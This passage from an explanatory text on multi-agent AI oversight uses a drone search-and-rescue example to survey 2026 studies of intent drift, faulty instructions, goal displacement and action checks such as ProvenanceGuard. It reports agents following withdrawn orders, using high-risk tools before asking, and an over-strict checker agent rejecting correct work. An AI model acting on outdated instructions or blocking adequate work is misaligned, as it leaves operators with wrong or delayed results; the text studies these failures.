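If 85 backbriefs in 100 are right, an operator soon learns to expect that, and may start approving them out of habit without reading them. The check then catches no misunderstandings, but it leaves a record that a person approved the plan, which could make everyone else less careful. Lahiri observes that programmers already accept AI-written code with little or no review, and concludes that formal specifications are the only check that can keep up. But his argument requires users to validate the specifications, and they can just as easily approve those out of habit.

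What-if tests help prevent the habit better than backbriefs do because the operator has to write an answer before seeing the team's. A backbrief could also require a choice, for instance by showing two search orders and having the operator pick one, instead of showing one with a button beneath it. It should also be short and start with whatever differs from the last mission. To find out whether operators still read backbriefs, a rescue service could plant an error, such as the wrong school, in some training backbriefs and count how many operators notice.

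## How do the agents stay with the operator's intent as things change?

A team that understood the command at take-off can still be doing the wrong search an hour later, sometimes because the operator has changed the aim. Suppose the exam ends at 15:30, and the operator tells the drones they may now fly right up to the school. If drone 5 still skips the corner of strip 9 beside the playing field, it is following a limit that the operator has lifted. This is intent drift, the failure in which agents keep acting on parts of a command that the operator has changed or withdrawn.

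A change in the situation can also make the plan unsuitable even when the aim stays the same. Drone 2 might discover that the footbridge has washed away, so the walker probably never reached the far bank, where half the team is searching. The operator can't correct the plan until drone 2 reports this.

Sometimes the only change is in an agent's priorities, when a subtask displaces the goal of the search. Drone 6 stops to photograph a rucksack, then spends fifteen minutes trying for a sharper picture while the light fades over its unsearched strip.

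### Measuring intent drift

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark to measure the first of these problems. The researchers took tasks that already had a scoring method, such as writing a program or querying a database, and split each one into separate requirements. A simulated user reveals these over many messages, adding some, replacing others and taking some back. The user's final requirements match the original task, so the researchers can score the agent's answer with the original method.

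The dialogues contain two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a value the user later replaces, such as the programming language to use. A decoy is a requirement the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the score. After the last change, the user asks for the final answer without repeating what still applies.

The researchers made easy, medium and hard dialogues from the same 627 tasks, adding more variants and decoys to raise the difficulty. Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.476 on the easy dialogues, 0.419 on the medium ones and 0.384 on the hard ones. The hard dialogues were also almost three times as long as the easy ones, which might have explained the drop. To test this, the researchers used a set of 125 tasks and gave each complete task in the first message, followed by messages that changed nothing. The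 score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 scored when the task was given in a single message. Dialogues of the same length with real changes scored 0.469.

Eight models each fully solved 58 to 64 percent of the tasks when a single message gave the final version, but only 18 to 26 percent in the hardest dialogues. Some of this loss isn't strictly intent drift, since agents often dropped a withdrawn requirement correctly, and a common mistake in tool-use tasks was to put a new value in the wrong place. A drone would make the same mistake if it received an update moving the landing deadline to 17:20 and changed the start time of its last strip instead.

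### An explicit list of what still applies

Shortening the conversation didn't reliably help. One program that kept a running summary scored 0.354 and another that compressed the history scored 0.392, compared with 0.367 for an agent that read everything. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one, or keep a conclusion after the reason for it is gone.

The researchers' own remedy, StateForge, has a second model update a list of active requirements after every message. The list separates what the user said from what the agent concluded, and removing a requirement also removes the conclusions that depended on it. In the valley, withdrawing the 300-metre limit would also delete "skip the corner of strip 9", which drone 5 had worked out from that limit. The agent reads the current list just before the user's latest message.

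StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message, so even correct information didn't fully undo the effect of the old conversation. After a large change, restarting an agent with the complete current order may therefore be better than continuing to correct it. A restarted drone would need its search results from the team's record, or it would search the same ground again.

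The list itself may not be what helped, since in a separate comparison, ordinary recaps that used as many model calls and tokens did not do clearly worse than StateForge. In another test, where an agent used tools in simulated delivery and travel services, the loss of partial credit disappeared when the user restated the whole final request. An operator can restate a request in one sentence, such as "We're still looking for one walker and still landing by 17:40, but you can now search up to the school." The tracking model can also be fairly small. One with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, so each drone might be able to carry its own.

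### Users who misspeak, change their minds and run out of patience

The simulated user in IntentFlux announces every change, whereas real operators often give faulty instructions and forget to mention that they want something else. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only faulty instructions, with an aim that never changed. Solvable tasks were altered so that the goal was unclear, an assumption was false, a detail was missing or wrong, or the wording was ambiguous. When seven models worked on operating systems and databases, their success rates fell by an average of 41 to 50 percent, depending on the fault. The average fall was only 13 to 34 percent with online services, so the study's headline figure of about 40 percent better describes the work on operating systems and databases.

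Letting agents ask questions raised their success on operating-system and database tasks, by about 20 percentage points on average when the request had a faulty detail, but lowered it on online-service tasks. Some agents asked a question and then broke the strict format that the tools required, although they had used the same tools correctly before. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. On operating-system and database tasks with high-risk tools, the models used such a tool before asking or refusing about 70 percent of the time when the request contained a false assumption or a faulty detail.

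*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift-Bench++, which adds users with changing aims and limited patience. In its shopping tasks, each question uses up two points of the user's patience and each rejected purchase uses up four. When too little patience remains for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user may change the aim as patience runs down, or because the agent's question makes them reconsider, and does not announce the change in full. An operator might also reconsider the aim if a drone asked, "Should we include the barns?"

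In the shop's customer-service tasks, a changing aim reduced success for every kind of agent:

| Agent | Success with a fixed aim | Success when the aim could change |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Asks when unsure | 86.9% | 67.6% |
| Asks, and learns from its earlier tasks | 86.4% | 71.4% |

When the aim could change, the share of questions that addressed something still unknown rose from 31 to 59 percent for the agent that learned from earlier tasks, but the share of hidden requirements it recovered fell from 83 to 50 percent. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 in the same arrangement asked about something still unknown in 76 percent of its questions but recovered only 13 percent of the requirements. Judging these agents by how many good questions they asked would greatly overstate their success.

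One shopping episode shows how an agent can get a useful answer and still fail to act on it. A user wanted hair extensions, and the agent asked about the colour and the maximum price. The user answered both questions, but the first question also led them to change their mind about quality without saying so. The agent then pressed the purchase button from a page where nothing was selected, and the rejection reduced the user's patience twice as much as the question had. The agent later bought an acceptable item. A drone could similarly ask how far to stay from the school, hear "300 metres", and enter the figure as an altitude.

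The study also examined 16,596 sessions on a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7 percent showed a mismatch between the request and the user's intent. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The mismatches include ordinary vague requests, so the figure doesn't measure how often people change their aims.

### When a subtask takes over

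An agent can lose track of its goal even when nobody has changed it. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this goal drift in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress in a film and then find another fact about her. Its first search finds her name, but the agent then searches for the film three more times. Each search is relevant to the film, so a check that looks at one action at a time might find nothing wrong.

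Agents with specialised roles can turn those roles into goals of their own. Shen and colleagues give the example of a checker that keeps rejecting correct answers because it accepts only those beyond doubt. The other agents then revise work that was already good enough, and may make it worse. If drone 6 had to approve each strip before the map showed it as searched, it could send its teammates back for a third and fourth pass over every shadow. The map would then be very reliable but cover only a few strips.

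Shen and colleagues trained a separate steering agent to watch for this. A quick check estimates whether intervening now would change the result. If the estimate is high enough, the steering agent reasons at more length and either adds a note to a message between agents or sends the work back. To train it, they took points from earlier runs and continued from each one several times, with different interventions and with none. They rewarded the steering agent for interventions that led to better answers than leaving the team alone.

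The test used a team of five agents that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The score measures the word overlap between the team's answer and the right answer.

| Steering | Average score | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
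| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor made the team slower and less accurate, much as the over-strict checker did. Training turned that loss into a gain of 5.3 points, mainly from questions that required several facts. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, even the trained supervisor lowered the score by about three points, probably because there was little to correct. The team and its supervisor used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may need less steering and may steer better without special training. But adding a supervisor won't necessarily help. A fixed limit, such as one repeat pass before the operator decides, is a simpler defence against an over-strict checker.

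Small mistakes in carrying out a plan can also add up until the agent is working on something else. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) trained one part of an agent to set intermediate goals and another to choose the actions, with practice in correcting its own errors. Using a Llama model on simulated science tasks, the agent scored 67.6 percent on familiar kinds of task, while an earlier two-level system scored 60.5 percent. On unfamiliar kinds, it scored 30.7 percent and the earlier system scored 34.4 percent, so the benefit may not extend to a search unlike those in training.

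### Tracing each action to its source

An agent can also check each action against the reasons for it. Provenance analysis traces a result back to where it came from, and She and colleagues apply it to the actions an agent proposes. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, examines every action that would change something outside the agent and blocks it if any of three checks fails:

1. The tool must suit the task. If a user says "request $30 from Daniel", a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
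2. The details must come from the user's words or from earlier results. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850, but $300 fails if the user said $30.
3. The context must support only one action. A language model looks for other reasonable actions without seeing the proposed one, so it has no choice to defend.

The second check exempts details that the agent is supposed to invent, such as the wording of an email, so the program can't check whether an email is what the user wanted.

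She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a language model whether an action matched the user's intent. Averaged over eleven models, the simple judgement missed 44.3 percent of the cases with unsupported actions in a set made up mostly of underspecified requests, while ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1 percent. On a broader set of office tasks, the simple judgement missed 32.4 percent and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7 percent. With GPT-5, however, the simple judgement did slightly better on the office tasks, so strong models may gain less from the extra structure.

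ProvenanceGuard's effect on false alarms is less certain. It stopped 14.5 percent of the cases where the agent had acted correctly, compared with 10.9 percent for the simple judgement, but there were only 34 such cases, too few to tell whether the difference was real. On office tasks that the agent had completed successfully, it intervened in 13.0 percent of cases, compared with 31.2 percent for the simple judgement. Not every intervention was a mistake, because some of those requests were vague enough to justify a question.

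Even a modest rate of false alarms could burden an operator. Suppose the drones propose 100 important actions, of which 10 have no proper support, and the program misses 2.1 percent of those 10 and stops 14.5 percent of the other 90. It would stop about 23 actions, 13 of them needlessly. If each took five minutes to answer, the operator would spend almost two hours on them. The third check would be especially troublesome in the valley, because a drone can reasonably start a strip from either end. That check should apply only to choices that affect teammates or that the drone can't undo.

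Two further limits matter when the aim changes. ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's own account of the subtask, so an action can pass because it fits a plan that has already gone wrong. An agent could also justify an action with an outdated instruction, as Drone 5 could by citing the original order about the school when it skips the corner of strip 9. Each action therefore has to trace back to the current order rather than to anything the operator has ever said.

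### Keeping one current order

The team needs one record of the operator's current intent, and each new version of the order needs a number. After the exam, it might contain these entries:

- **Order 4, 15:30.** Find one missing walker. Land by 17:40.
- **Withdrawn by the operator:** stay 300 metres from the school.
- **Withdrawn as a result:** skip the corner of strip 9.
- **Assumption behind the search order:** the walker could cross the footbridge.

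The phrase "as ordered" is ambiguous once there have been four orders. If each drone includes the order's version number in its reports, the orchestrator can see that drone 5 is still working from order 3.

The last entry helps when the situation changes. When drone 2 finds the bridge gone, it can look up which decisions depended on the bridge and report them together. Limits, like the 5 percent detour in the story of the uncrewed ambulance, should trigger other reports. A drone might report when it expects to leave a strip unfinished or miss the landing deadline. If the limits are too tight, though, the reports become a burden. Six drones that each send two reports an hour, at two minutes per report, take up 24 minutes of the operator's time every hour.

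Every drone needs to know when the aim changes, and STEAM's duty to notify covers the case where only one of them hears about it. If each drone has a 90 percent chance of receiving a message, a single attempt will often miss at least one of the six. Three independent attempts would reach all six 99.4 percent of the time, but the attempts aren't independent if a drone stays behind a ridge. Each drone should confirm which version it has received and preferably state what it will now do differently, because "order 4 received" confirms only that the message arrived.

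Each drone should apply a new limit, such as "a helicopter is landing on the school field", as soon as it receives it, without waiting for the other drones. But a drone handing over a strip should wait until the other drone has accepted it. If drone 3 gives up strip 8 before drone 4 accepts it, the strip may have no drone.

### When a drone is out of contact

A drone without a radio link can't learn that the aim has changed, and its teammates can't tell whether it has. Suppose operators change the aim at random, once every two hours on average. After 20 minutes of silence, the chance that a drone's order is out of date is 1 − e^(−20/120), or about 15 percent. After an hour it is 39 percent. (The rate is invented, but a service could estimate its own from old logs.)

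When an agent stops receiving messages, it makes sense for its permissions to expire and its limits to remain. Permission to fly low beside the school might expire after ten minutes, because a helicopter could have arrived since. A drone that never heard that the exam had ended would keep its distance from the school and mark the corner of strip 9 as unsearched. It would skip a corner it could have searched, but another drone can search it later.

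The rest of the team should assume that a drone that has stopped responding is still following the last order it confirmed, and shouldn't rely on it for anything new. If they give its strip to another drone, the worst likely result is that both search the same ground, provided they fly at different altitudes. If they assign the silent drone a new strip and it never receives the order, that strip goes unsearched.

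A deputy can take over when contact with the orchestrator is lost, but the orchestrator may still be working on the other side of the ridge, and each could then issue its own order 5. The deputy's orders should therefore carry a separate label, such as 4-D1, and apply only to the drones the deputy can reach. When contact returns, each drone should report what it did and under which order before it takes on more shared work. The orchestrator can then merge the search results. If the two sets of orders conflict about the aim, the operator has to decide which aim to follow.

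### After the search

A map full of searched strips doesn't show whether the team kept to the operator's intent. To find out, the operator needs to compare the flight logs with what they wanted at each stage. The version numbers help to separate failures that look alike on the map:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The drone followed order 3 before order 4 reached it | Late notice | Repeat notices; let permissions expire sooner |
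| The drone confirmed order 4 but still followed order 3 | Intent drift | Restate the whole order, or restart the agent with it |
| The drone followed order 4, but the operator meant something else | Unclear order or wrong reading | Define the term; add a what-if test |
| The drone kept to a plan after its assumption had failed | No report | Record the assumption and add a limit |
| The drone kept improving work that was already good enough | Goal displacement | Limit repeat passes |

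As in a what-if test, the operator should write down what they wanted before looking at the log, ideally when giving each order. Once someone has found the walker at the hut, "search the hut first" will seem like what the operator meant. The comparison should also include successful searches, since a drone could miss order 4 and still succeed by luck. Over time, these notes would give a rescue service the record of past commands and their meanings that it needs to set a cut-off and train agents to ask.
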